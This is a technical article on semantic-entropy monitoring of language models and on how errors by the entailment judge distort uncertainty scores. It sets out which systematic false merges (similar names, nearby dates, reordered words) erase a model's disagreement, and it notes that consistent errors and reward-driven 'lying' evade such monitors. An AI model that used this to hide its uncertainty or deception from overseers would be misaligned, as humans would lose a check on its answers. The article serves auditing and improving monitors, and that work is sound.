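# Entailment models as judges in uncertainty-based monitoring of language models: errors, exploitation and audits

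## What the entailment model does inside an uncertainty monitor

Large language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, and the text of a single answer does not reliably show whether it is false. One way to look for false answers is uncertainty-based monitoring, which asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measures how much the answers differ. The model probably has a firm basis for its answers if they agree and no firm basis if they keep changing, although it can also make the same mistake every time.

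An uncertainty monitor has to compare the meanings of sampled answers rather than their wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. Semantic entropy, the best-known method for this, leaves the comparison to a second model, the judge, which is usually much smaller than the monitored one. The judge decides whether two answers mean the same thing, the monitor groups the answers by those decisions, and a short formula turns the groups into a score. Wrong decisions enter the score in the same way as right ones, so they can't be detected from the score alone.

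### Natural language inference

The usual judge is a model for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts. The first text is the premise and the second the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if the reader would conclude that it is false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Take the premise "The clinic moved to Leeds in 2019":

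- "The clinic has changed its address" is an entailment.
- "The clinic moved to save on rent" is neutral.
- "The clinic has been in Leeds since 2005" is a contradiction.

Entailment has a direction, so "The clinic moved to Leeds in 2019" entails "The clinic moved", but not the reverse. The standard is a reader's ordinary judgement, which is looser than logical proof, and readers differ. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced 570,152 labelled sentence pairs and gathered four extra judgements on about a tenth of them. For the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

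Most judges in this literature learned the task from a later collection, MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman built from ten genres of written and spoken English (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). It has 433,000 pairs, with 392,702 in the training set according to Hugging Face's *Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference* dataset card. The training set covers only five of the ten genres, and the other five are used to test how well a model handles unfamiliar text (*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, 2018). Williams, Nangia and Bowman give an example from fiction in *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*. The premise is "The Old One always comforted Ca'daan, except today" and the hypothesis is "Ca'daan knew the Old One very well". The label is neutral because the hypothesis is likely but the premise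 doesn't settle it. Such pairs are quite different from the rival answers to one question that a monitor gives the judge.

A model fine-tuned on MNLI takes two texts and returns a probability for each of the three labels. Uncertainty monitors often use DeBERTa-large-MNLI. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes its base model, a Microsoft language model for reading and classifying text.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

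*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. The version most people cite comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature. Both methods sample several answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups.

The monitor draws M answers (usually ten in both papers) to the same question from one model, changing only the random seed. The 2024 experiments used a temperature of 1 for these samples (temperature sets how often the model picks less likely words). The experimenters also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and graded it as right or wrong. The score for the answer a user would see is therefore based on ten other answers that the user never sees. Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures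 gave more varied but less accurate answers, and that 0.5 worked best for their models.

The monitor groups two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. One direction is not enough because, as in the clinic example, a longer sentence can entail a shorter one and still carry more information. The judge's input must also include the question. "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris." With DeBERTa as judge, the input is the question with one answer, a separator, and the question again with the other answer. A second call swaps the answers to test the other direction.

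The grouping algorithm works through the answers in order:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions.
3. If both directions come back as entailment, add the answer to that cluster.
4. If it matches no cluster, start a new one with it.
5. Go on until no answers remain.

Comparing each new answer with only the first member of each cluster can save many calls to the judge. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 calls, and the algorithm needs all of them only when no two answers match. When all ten match, it needs nine comparisons. This shortcut relies on transitivity: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's verdicts may not be, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. The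 judge may also never compare the fourth and ninth answers directly, even if they end up in the same cluster.

Implementations use different criteria for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues use the classifier's predicted label. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) instead requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in each direction. Because the classifier chooses among three labels, the most probable one can have a probability below 0.5, so the two rules will sometimes give different results for a borderline pair.

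**Computing the entropy.** Write x for the question, s for an answer and c for a cluster. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

The result is zero when all the probability sits in one cluster, and it grows as the probability spreads over more of them.

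Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" and a model that gives three answers:

| Answer | Probability | Probability of its cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | (same cluster) |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without grouping, the three answers contribute 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230 to the entropy (in natural logarithms), for a total of 0.94. With grouping, the Paris cluster contributes 0.095 and London still contributes 0.230, for a total of 0.33. The drop of almost two thirds comes entirely from the judge's single verdict that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equivalent.

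A monitor can't list every possible answer, so it has to estimate the entropy from samples, and the two papers do this differently. Farquhar and colleagues compute each answer's probability from its average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't look improbable merely for being long. They then rescale the cluster probabilities to sum to one and put them into the formula above. The estimator printed in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages −log P over the clusters, weighting each equally. On the Paris numbers it would return about 1.20, where the entropy formula returns 0.33. The two scores are on different scales, so a threshold tuned on one can't be used with the other, and an auditor needs to know which formula a monitor uses to interpret its threshold.

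There is also a discrete form, which needs no probabilities from the monitored model at all. It estimates the probability of a cluster as its share of the M sampled answers:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i} \frac{|C_i|}{M}\,\log\frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

Five samples of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London" give the same 0.33 as before. Farquhar and colleagues used this form for GPT-4, which did not expose output probabilities at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the full version on models where they could run both. It is the natural choice for monitoring a model through a commercial interface that returns only text. Some implementations scale the result to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by log M, its maximum value.

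The judge has even more influence in the discrete version. The full version weights each answer by the monitored model's own probabilities, but the discrete score for a given set of ten answers depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Ten answers can form only 42 patterns of cluster sizes, so the score can take at most 42 values, and the judge's entailment decisions determine which one.

### How well the score predicts errors

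The standard measure of an uncertainty monitor is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The 2023 experiments used four open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a trivia question set, the largest model's ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when its answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of clusters, which the judge alone determines, had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, the AUROC was 0.66 for the number of clusters and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

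In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. Averaged over the 30 pairs of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which skips the grouping. This means that, given a random wrong answer and a random right one, semantic entropy ranks them the wrong way round about one time in five, and naive entropy almost one time in three. Two other baselines scored about the same as naive entropy: asking the model whether its own answer was true (0.698) and a classifier trained on the model's internal states (0.687). Semantic entropy's AUROC was fairly even across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81.

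Grouping had helped much less the year before. In the 2023 experiments, it improved on length-normalised entropy without grouping by under three points on TriviaQA (0.828 against 0.802) and under two on CoQA (0.767 against 0.753). The most likely reason is that many of the 2023 answers were a word or a short phrase, while the 2024 prompt asked for a full sentence, which allows many more ways to say the same thing. The models changed too, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the entailment model improves the score most on full-sentence answers, which are also harder for it to judge.

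People often quote the figure of 0.790 without its conditions. The judge was GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model prompted for the task, so the figure is not direct evidence about a monitor that uses DeBERTa. The six monitored models all date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The experimenters also withheld the supporting passages that some of the datasets include, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The setting therefore differs from that of a system that looks up documents before it answers.

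Longer texts need an extra stage because two paragraphs can agree on some points and not on others. Farquhar and colleagues tested one on GPT-4 biographies of 21 little-documented people. A language model broke each biography into factual claims, 150 in all, and wrote questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the monitor computed discrete semantic entropy over those answers plus the original claim and averaged the results over the questions. This method beat both baselines on AUROC, but each score depended on clusters of only four answers.

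### What the score cannot catch

Semantic entropy uses repeated sampling to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so don't repeat reliably. In the Nature paper's example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, to the same prompt.

A model that gives the same wrong answer each time gets a low uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and they think these need separate treatment. Kuhn and colleagues had already written that their method does not protect against deception. In a November 2026 survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's samples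 agree on a wrong answer. Semantic uncertainty is low, although the model's internal state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty.

A better judge would not help detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Even a perfect judge would put ten identical wrong answers in one cluster, and the entropy would be zero. The benchmark results include such errors because the experimenters scored every wrong answer, not just the confabulated ones, so Farquhar and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. But the 0.790 reflects the mix of errors those models made on those questions, and a monitor would score lower on a model whose remaining errors are mostly systematic.

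### Uses in oversight

The simplest use is a threshold above which the system declines to answer. Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accuracy rises as the system refuses more of the high-entropy questions. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, trained the model itself to refuse. They sampled ten answers per training question from Llama 3 8B, computed the discrete score, replaced the target answer with "I don't know the answer" wherever the score exceeded a threshold, and fine-tuned on the result. Hallucination rates fell by up to 30.1% on sentence-length answers relative to earlier fine-tuning methods, and by up to 8.7% on short ones. In this design the model learns from the judge's mistakes because they enter the training targets, so replacing the judge afterwards would not remove them.

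A system can also pass a question on instead of refusing to answer it. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* studies semantic entropy as a signal for when to route a query to another model. The same rule can be used to send queries to a human reviewer. The paper considers the model's confidence in its own tokens alongside semantic entropy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero semantic entropy but may still assign that answer a low probability.

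A high score can also mean that the question was unclear, in which case the sensible response is to ask for clarification. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the uncertainty that clarification would remove from the rest. They tested this on 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. When uncertainty was measured with semantic entropy, a small Gemma model's total uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying the ambiguous questions (AUROC 0.52), while the part that clarification would remove reached 0.66. Liang and colleagues add two responses: revising an answer that the supplied documents may not support, and reviewing the reasoning behind it.

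Auditors can also treat agreement among responses as the warning sign. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) looked for models that respond to certain images with an unusually uniform stance. It showed six vision-language models the same pictures on 19 sensitive topics and drew ten responses to each prompt. A prompted language model, Qwen3-4B, judged entailment, and the audit clustered the responses of all six models together. It then flagged cases where one model's responses fell into few clusters and differed from those of its peers. For instance, one model framed McDonald's around labour exploitation and harm to health while the others gave mixed descriptions. The audit flagged 142 cases, 96% of them with zero entropy, and human reviewers confirmed 137. The number of cases it missed is unknown. If the judge wrongly groups unlike answers together, this audit produces a false alarm, whereas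 in an ordinary monitor the same error hides a problem.

All of these are research prototypes. The papers report experiments on benchmark questions or one-off audits, and none documents a monitor in regular use. They can't establish whether companies run such monitors internally.

### Why the judge is easy to overlook

In the original papers, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues both write that any NLI system could serve as the judge. Kuhn and colleagues mention DeBERTa's size mainly to show that grouping adds little computation beyond sampling. Both teams checked the judge against human labels. Later papers have mostly reused the judge and cited those checks.

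The habit persisted in papers from November 2026. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) uses normalised semantic entropy to decide how much weight to give a language model's opinion on cause and effect. DeBERTa-large-MNLI groups the responses. The paper says this procedure treats differently worded responses with the same causal interpretation as one outcome and keeps substantively different ones apart, as a judge without errors would. Vashurin and colleagues name the same model in an appendix. *Anchor and Check* (2026) mentions only "a small NLI cross-encoder" (a model that reads both texts together) in its main text and leaves the details to an appendix. It is more careful than most, since it reports that 8% of 200 merged pairs it checked were clearly wrong and states that the effect of such merges on each method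 remains untested.

These papers monitor models from 2026 with a judge whose base model dates from 2020. This doesn't prove the judge is inadequate, because comparing two short answers is much easier than producing them. But the judge has stayed the same while the answers it compares have changed a good deal.

Published sources disagree about the size of the entailment model. Both original papers give DeBERTa-large 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times the 350 million that *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists for DeBERTa-large-MNLI, with 24 layers of width 1,024. *SePer* uses entailment to measure how much a retrieved document helps a model. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. *DeBERTa* gives the same dimensions and compares the large model with others of similar size, one of which has 336 million parameters. A standard layer of that width holds about 12.6 million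 weights, so 24 of them hold about 300 million, before counting the vocabulary. The larger figure may belong to a related model, since the biggest DeBERTa in *SePer*'s list has 1.3 billion parameters. A smaller judge would strengthen the argument about compute.

The choice of judge can likewise change from one paper to the next. Dai and colleagues write that they follow the two original papers in their choice of entailment model, but they run deberta-v2-xlarge-mnli, a 710-million-parameter model that neither paper names in its description of the method. A citation is therefore weak evidence of which judge a monitor uses. The exact model name in the running code is better evidence, and an audit has to start there.

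## How a wrong equivalence judgement changes the uncertainty score

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. In a false merge, it puts answers with different meanings in one cluster, which lowers the uncertainty score. In a false split, it puts answers with the same meaning in different clusters, which raises the score.

A false merge hides disagreement between the model's answers, so it can suppress an alarm about an answer the model was making up. A false split makes consistent answers look different, which can raise a needless alarm. That alarm leads to a refusal or takes up some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer will see ten versions of one answer and can work out what happened. A suppressed alarm is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look at the question.

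### The size of a single error

Suppose two clusters hold shares p and q of the sampled answers. Separately they contribute −p log p − q log q to the entropy, and merged they contribute −(p+q) log(p+q). The other clusters contribute the same amount either way, so the merge lowers the score by

$$\Delta = p\log\frac{p+q}{p} + q\log\frac{p+q}{q} = (p+q)\;h\!\left(\frac{p}{p+q}\right)$$

Here h(t) = −t log t − (1−t) log(1−t) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a two-way split with shares t and 1−t. It is largest for an even split, where it equals log 2, or 0.693 in natural logarithms. A false split of one cluster into parts p and q raises the score by the same Δ.

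With ten samples and the discrete score, some typical errors look like this:

| True cluster sizes | Judge's cluster sizes | Error | True score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | False merge | 0.693 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 10 | False merge | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 4, 6 | False merge | 1.089 | 0.673 |
| Ten single answers | One pair, eight singles | False merge | 2.303 | 2.164 |
| 10 | 9, 1 | False split | 0 | 0.325 |
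| 5, 5 | 5, 4, 1 | False split | 0.693 | 0.943 |

Wrongly merging two clusters lowers the score most when they are equal in size and together hold all the answers. This is also the clearest case of a model being split between two answers. Errors that involve a single stray answer change the score less, by between 0.139 and 0.325. If an answer is moved from its own cluster to a wrong one, leaving the first raises the score and joining the second lowers it, so the two effects nearly cancel. For example, moving one answer in a 5/5 split makes it 6/4, and the score only falls from 0.693 to 0.673.

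The formula also covers the version of the score that weights answers by the monitored model's probabilities, with p and q as cluster probabilities. It doesn't cover the estimator printed by Kuhn and colleagues, which gives every cluster equal weight. With that estimator, a merge can raise the score. If three clusters have probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, merging the two large ones raises the score from 1.78 to 1.97, because the improbable cluster's weight in the average increases from a third to a half.

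### How errors on pairs accumulate

A monitor makes many comparisons per question, so a judge that is usually right about a single pair can still often cause a set of answers to be grouped wrongly. When the grouping algorithm receives ten answers that all mean the same thing, it compares the other nine with the first and returns a single cluster only if the judge finds all nine equivalent to it. If each comparison independently misses the equivalence with probability e, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − e)⁹.

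The judge that Kuhn and colleagues used disagreed with human labels 7.3% of the time on TriviaQA. Putting e = 0.073 into the formula gives 49%, so the monitor would report some disagreement on about half of the questions that the model answered with perfect consistency. Exactly one answer splits off in 36% of cases, giving a score of 0.325, and two or more split off in another 14%. The average score is about 0.19, where a perfect judge would give zero.

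This calculation is an illustration and probably overstates the problem. It treats the whole 7.3% as false splits, although that figure covers errors of both kinds. It also treats the nine comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same first answer. If that answer is oddly worded, many comparisons will fail together. For a given average error rate, concentrating the failures like this makes fewer questions fragment, but those that do fragment more badly. Samples are also often word-for-word identical, and the judge should rarely fail on those.

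Drawing more samples makes fragmentation more likely. Under the same assumptions, the judge breaks up a unanimous set 26% of the time with five samples and 76% of the time with twenty.

The two-way entailment test also makes false splits more likely than false merges. Missing entailment in one direction is enough to split an equivalent pair, while a false merge requires the judge to report entailment in both. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, independently, and neither of two different answers entails the other. It would then split 9.75% of equivalent pairs and merge only 0.25% of different ones. The real gap is likely to be smaller, since a judge that confuses two names will often confuse them in both directions.

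The algorithm has the most chances to make a false merge when the answers all differ, because it then makes all 45 comparisons. If each comparison has a 1% chance of producing a false merge, at least one false merge happens 36% of the time. But merging two single answers lowers a score of 2.303 by only 0.139, so the question would almost certainly still trigger an alarm.

### Random and systematic errors

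The same error rate can be nearly harmless or disable the monitor, depending on whether the errors are random. Suppose the model gives five answers with one meaning and five with another, and the judge never separates answers with the same meaning but merges answers with different meanings 8% of the time, at random. The judge compares each answer in the later cluster once, with the first member of the earlier cluster. On average the earlier cluster absorbs 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 answers, and the mean score falls from 0.693 to 0.682. The chance that it absorbs all five is about three in a million.

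If ten sampled answers are split between two meanings, a judge that always confuses those meanings puts all ten in one cluster. The uncertainty score is then zero, and it stays zero for new samples with the same two meanings. A judge that always confuses 8% of all pairs of rival meanings, and no others, could have the same benchmark error rate as a judge that makes its errors at random. We therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy how much disagreement a monitor will miss.

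The 8% is taken from the audit in *Anchor and Check*, where it is the share of merged pairs that were clearly wrong. The chance of wrongly merging two different answers was much lower there, probably well under 1%, since the judge merged only 9,812 of 297,463 pairs. But the wrong merges don't look random. Ten of the 16 joined distinct short proper nouns or names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". If the judge reliably makes that mistake, a model that alternates between those two answers will look certain every time.

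False splits can also be systematic. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested this with sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When one correct answer was short and the other long, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the French capital, entailment models gave a mean similarity of only 0.29. When a model's correct full-sentence answer was paired with the bare reference answer, the mean was 0.27. These results suggest that a model which gives the bare name half the time and a full sentence the other half could get an uncertainty score of up to 0.693 even though all its answers mean the same thing. The size of the error can't be calculated directly from these figures, because mean similarity is not a rate of false splits. Many such errors probably arise from surface features that entailment models learned in training.

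Better clustering can remove random errors. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) models the judge's verdicts as random links between answers, with one link probability for equivalent pairs and a lower one for different pairs. The method asks the judge about every pair, then applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. One wrong verdict has little effect because an answer's other links outweigh it. Liu proves that the error in the entropy is at most a constant times the share of answers in the wrong cluster, and that this error shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows, under the assumptions of the random-link model.

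For two equal clusters, the constant is at least 5.4, so the bound allows a shift of about 0.54 when one answer in ten is misplaced, although the actual shift is 0.02. More importantly, the proof holds only if the judge links equivalent pairs more often than different ones and its errors are independent. If the judge always confuses two meanings, it links answers across them as often as within them, and no clustering method can recover the difference from those verdicts.

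Some designs also let one random error affect many scores. Vashurin and colleagues pool the answers for a question, cluster them once, and reuse that grouping for every model and every clarification of the question. This keeps the entropies comparable, but it also carries any wrong merge into all of them.

### When the verdicts do not fit together

Verdicts sort answers into non-overlapping clusters only if every answer matches itself, every match holds in both directions, and any two answers that match a third also match each other. Testing entailment both ways guarantees only the second condition.

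An entailment judge can even fail to match an answer with itself. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, report that Farquhar and colleagues' code occasionally put identical strings in different clusters because of DeBERTa's errors. Presumably, DeBERTa failed to classify a text as entailing itself. They treated this as a bug and fixed it. Checking for exact matches before calling the judge, as *Anchor and Check* does, prevents this error.

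Failures of transitivity are harder to fix. *Anchor and Check* gives an example from a rule for comparing dates, in which a missing month or day matches anything. Under this rule "2000" matches both "2000-01-01" and "2000-02-02", which don't match each other. An entailment judge that overlooks differences in detail would behave the same way, and the clusters would then depend on which answer came first:

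- If "2000" comes first, both full dates match it. All three answers form one cluster, and the score is 0.
- If either full date comes first, "2000" joins it and the other date starts a new cluster. The score is 0.637.

Answer order can still change the score with ten samples. Suppose four answers give the January date, four give the February date and two say only "2000". With the same judge and the same ten answers, there is a 20% probability that a vague answer comes first, in which case the score is 0 and misses an even disagreement between two dates. Otherwise the score is 0.673. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on order. They write that this caused no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs, but they give no measurement. An auditor can easily measure the effect by shuffling stored answers and clustering them again.

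Linking answers through chains removes the dependence on order. Liao and colleagues compare every pair, link two answers wherever the judge finds entailment both ways, and treat each connected group as a cluster. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers about images, does much the same but adds a filter to stop contradictory answers from merging. But one wrong link joins two whole clusters. A 5/5 split contains 25 pairs of different answers, and if each pair had an independent 8% chance of a false link, the disagreement would vanish 88% of the time. Even a 1% chance per pair would erase it 22% of the time. When answers were compared with the first member of each cluster instead, the judge with the 8% error rate lowered the score by only 0.011 on average.

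Chaining is much better at resisting random false splits. At the 7.3% failure rate used above, ten equivalent answers would be split into separate clusters less than once in a million questions, because an answer stays in the cluster as long as it has one good link to the rest. The safer method therefore depends on which errors the judge makes. Liao and colleagues instruct the judge to "ignore differences in wording or detail level", which should reduce false splits but makes chains like the one through "2000" more likely. Their audit also groups the answers of six models at once, so there are many more pairs that could be wrongly linked.

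### Rankings and alarm thresholds

A good AUROC doesn't show that a monitor's threshold is in the right place, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge's errors added 0.3 to every score, the order and the AUROC would stay the same. But with a fixed threshold of 0.5, a right answer with a true score of 0.325 would now score 0.625 and raise a false alarm. A uniform downward shift would also leave AUROC unchanged, but the monitor would miss wrong answers it used to catch.

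With ten samples, the score can take only certain values, the lowest being 0, 0.325, 0.500 and 0.611. A monitor with a threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.325 therefore raises an alarm over a single stray answer. In the earlier example with a 7.3% failure rate, such a monitor would raise needless alarms on 49% of the questions the model answered consistently. A threshold between 0.325 and 0.500 would cut this to 14%, but the monitor would then also ignore a genuine disagreement in which one answer differs from the other nine. One of the rules that *Anchor and Check* tests is to act only when all samples agree, so a single false split prevents action.

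In practice, errors can't shift every score equally, because scores are limited to between zero and log 10. Errors usually shift the scores of some questions more than others, which changes the ranking. When *Anchor and Check* replaced exact matching with a small entailment model on two short-answer tasks, AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement. Exact matching treats every paraphrase as a different answer, but on those short answers the entailment model's mistakes seem to have lowered AUROC more than recognising paraphrases raised it. Hoche and colleagues changed the comparison step in existing methods and kept the formulas that turn comparisons into a score. AUROC improved in 120 of 126 settings, and their best variant averaged 0.76 against 0.68 for the strongest baseline, so better comparisons can evidently improve the ranking.

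AUROC may fall only modestly even when a monitor can no longer detect some wrong answers. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.79, and systematic false merges reduce the scores of a random tenth of its wrong answers to zero. If half of the right answers also score zero, each affected wrong answer ties with those and ranks below the rest. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for the affected answers is 0.25. The overall AUROC becomes 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.74, but no threshold can catch any of the affected answers without flagging every question.

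### The score is already too low at ten samples

The discrete score would be biased low even with a perfect judge. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so its true entropy is 0.693. Ten samples seldom split 5/5, and every other split gives a lower score. The average score over all possible draws is 0.640. The bias is larger when there are many possible meanings, because ten samples miss the rare ones.

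*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the discrete score was too low on average at ordinary sample sizes, taking the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. It tested five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. The gap was widest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have several correct answers. The mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 on BioASQ, against 0.09 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, whose questions have one correct answer. The direction of the bias follows from theory, but its measured size is less certain because the 100-sample reference also relies on an entailment model, and any false splits among those 100 answers would raise the reference value.

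McCabe and colleagues point out that false splits can push the final score the other way. The two errors may then partly cancel, so an average score can look right although both the judge and the estimate are wrong. Correcting the judge's errors could make the average entropy less accurate, because it would remove one error and leave the other.

False splits do not reliably cancel the sampling bias for any particular question. When a model always gives the same answer, there is no sampling bias to offset, so wrongly splitting off one answer adds the full 0.325. When the model's answers are evenly divided between two meanings, the bias is about 0.05, but wrongly splitting one answer off from a 5/5 sample adds 0.25. When there are many rare meanings, the bias can be large, but wrongly separating a pair of equivalent answers adds only 0.139.

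Statistical corrections for small samples can increase the error caused by a false split. McCabe and colleagues tested an estimator from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. Applied to answers, the estimator treats single-member clusters as a sign of meanings not yet sampled, and a false split often creates such a cluster. For ten equivalent answers with one wrongly split off, the uncorrected score is 0.325 and the corrected one is 0.526, although the true entropy is zero. The improved estimator they propose uses single-member clusters in a similar way. Ciosek and colleagues take a Bayesian approach to small samples. Their method matched the AUROC of the earlier method with 59% as many samples, but it also takes the judge's clusters as given.

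## Shortcuts that entailment models learn, and the grouping errors they predict

Many of the judge's systematic errors start in its training. An entailment model learns from labelled pairs of texts, so it can learn to rely on any surface feature that happens to predict the label, such as the number of words the two texts share. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It works on test pairs from the same source as the training data but fails on pairs where the label it predicts doesn't match what the texts mean.

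Researchers found the best-known shortcuts in 2018 and 2019 by giving models one premise and one hypothesis at a time. But a monitor checks each pair of answers in both directions, so a shortcut can cause a false merge only if it works in both directions.

The table below gives the grouping error that each weakness predicts. "Observed" means that researchers saw the error when a judge compared sampled answers. "Inferred" means that the error is inferred only from results on NLI benchmarks.

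| Weakness | Example pair of answers | Predicted error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words that suggest a label | "He resigned over the scandal" / "He resigned because of the scandal" | False split | Inferred |
| Same words in a different order | "A sued B" / "B sued A" | False merge | Inferred |
| Negation words that suggest contradiction | "The bridge is not open" / "The bridge is closed" | False split | Inferred |
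| Numerals against number words | "12" / "twelve" | False split | Observed |
| Nearby dates | "1848" / "1849" | False merge | Observed |
| Similar names | "kiwano" / "kiwi" | False merge | Observed |
| Unfamiliar input format | Near-identical answers inside a question-and-answer template | False split | Observed |
| Sensitivity to rewording | "Sweat built up upon his face" / "The sweat had built up on his face" | False split | Inferred |

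### Cues in the hypothesis alone

For each premise in MNLI and in SNLI, its 2015 predecessor, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Many fell into habits, as the hypotheses for one SNLI premise show. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The false hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The possible one adds that she sells them "to help provide for her family", and the true one has "at least three people" on the dock.

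Because of these habits, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to do this. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat that baseline on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. The cues are therefore weaker in MNLI, which most judges were trained on, but still strong.

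Generic words such as "animal" and "some" suggest entailment, "because" and added statements of purpose suggest neutral, and negation suggests contradiction. Hypothesis length is also a cue, though a weaker one in MNLI than in SNLI. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

A cue in the data doesn't prove that a trained model uses it. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the classifier got right without seeing the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. This gap is consistent with the model relying on the cues, although the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

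The cues persist in newer data. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, made new test pairs by replacing single words in SNLI and MNLI, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis still scored 57% and 51%, against 33% for random guessing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in three datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets worked better on the others than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models share some cues of their own.

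In a monitor, each answer is the hypothesis in one of the two calls, so a cue against entailment can block a match whichever answer contains it. A cue for entailment, however, has to be in both answers to help cause a merge. Hypothesis cues should therefore mostly cause false splits.

Answers that contain a blocking cue would also fail to match each other. Suppose ten answers mean the same thing, three of them contain the cue, and the cue always blocks entailment. The clusters then have sizes 7, 1, 1 and 1, and the discrete score is 0.940 instead of zero. If the three answers had matched each other, the score would be 0.611. This is a worst case, because a real model's output also depends on the rest of the two texts.

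### Word overlap and word order

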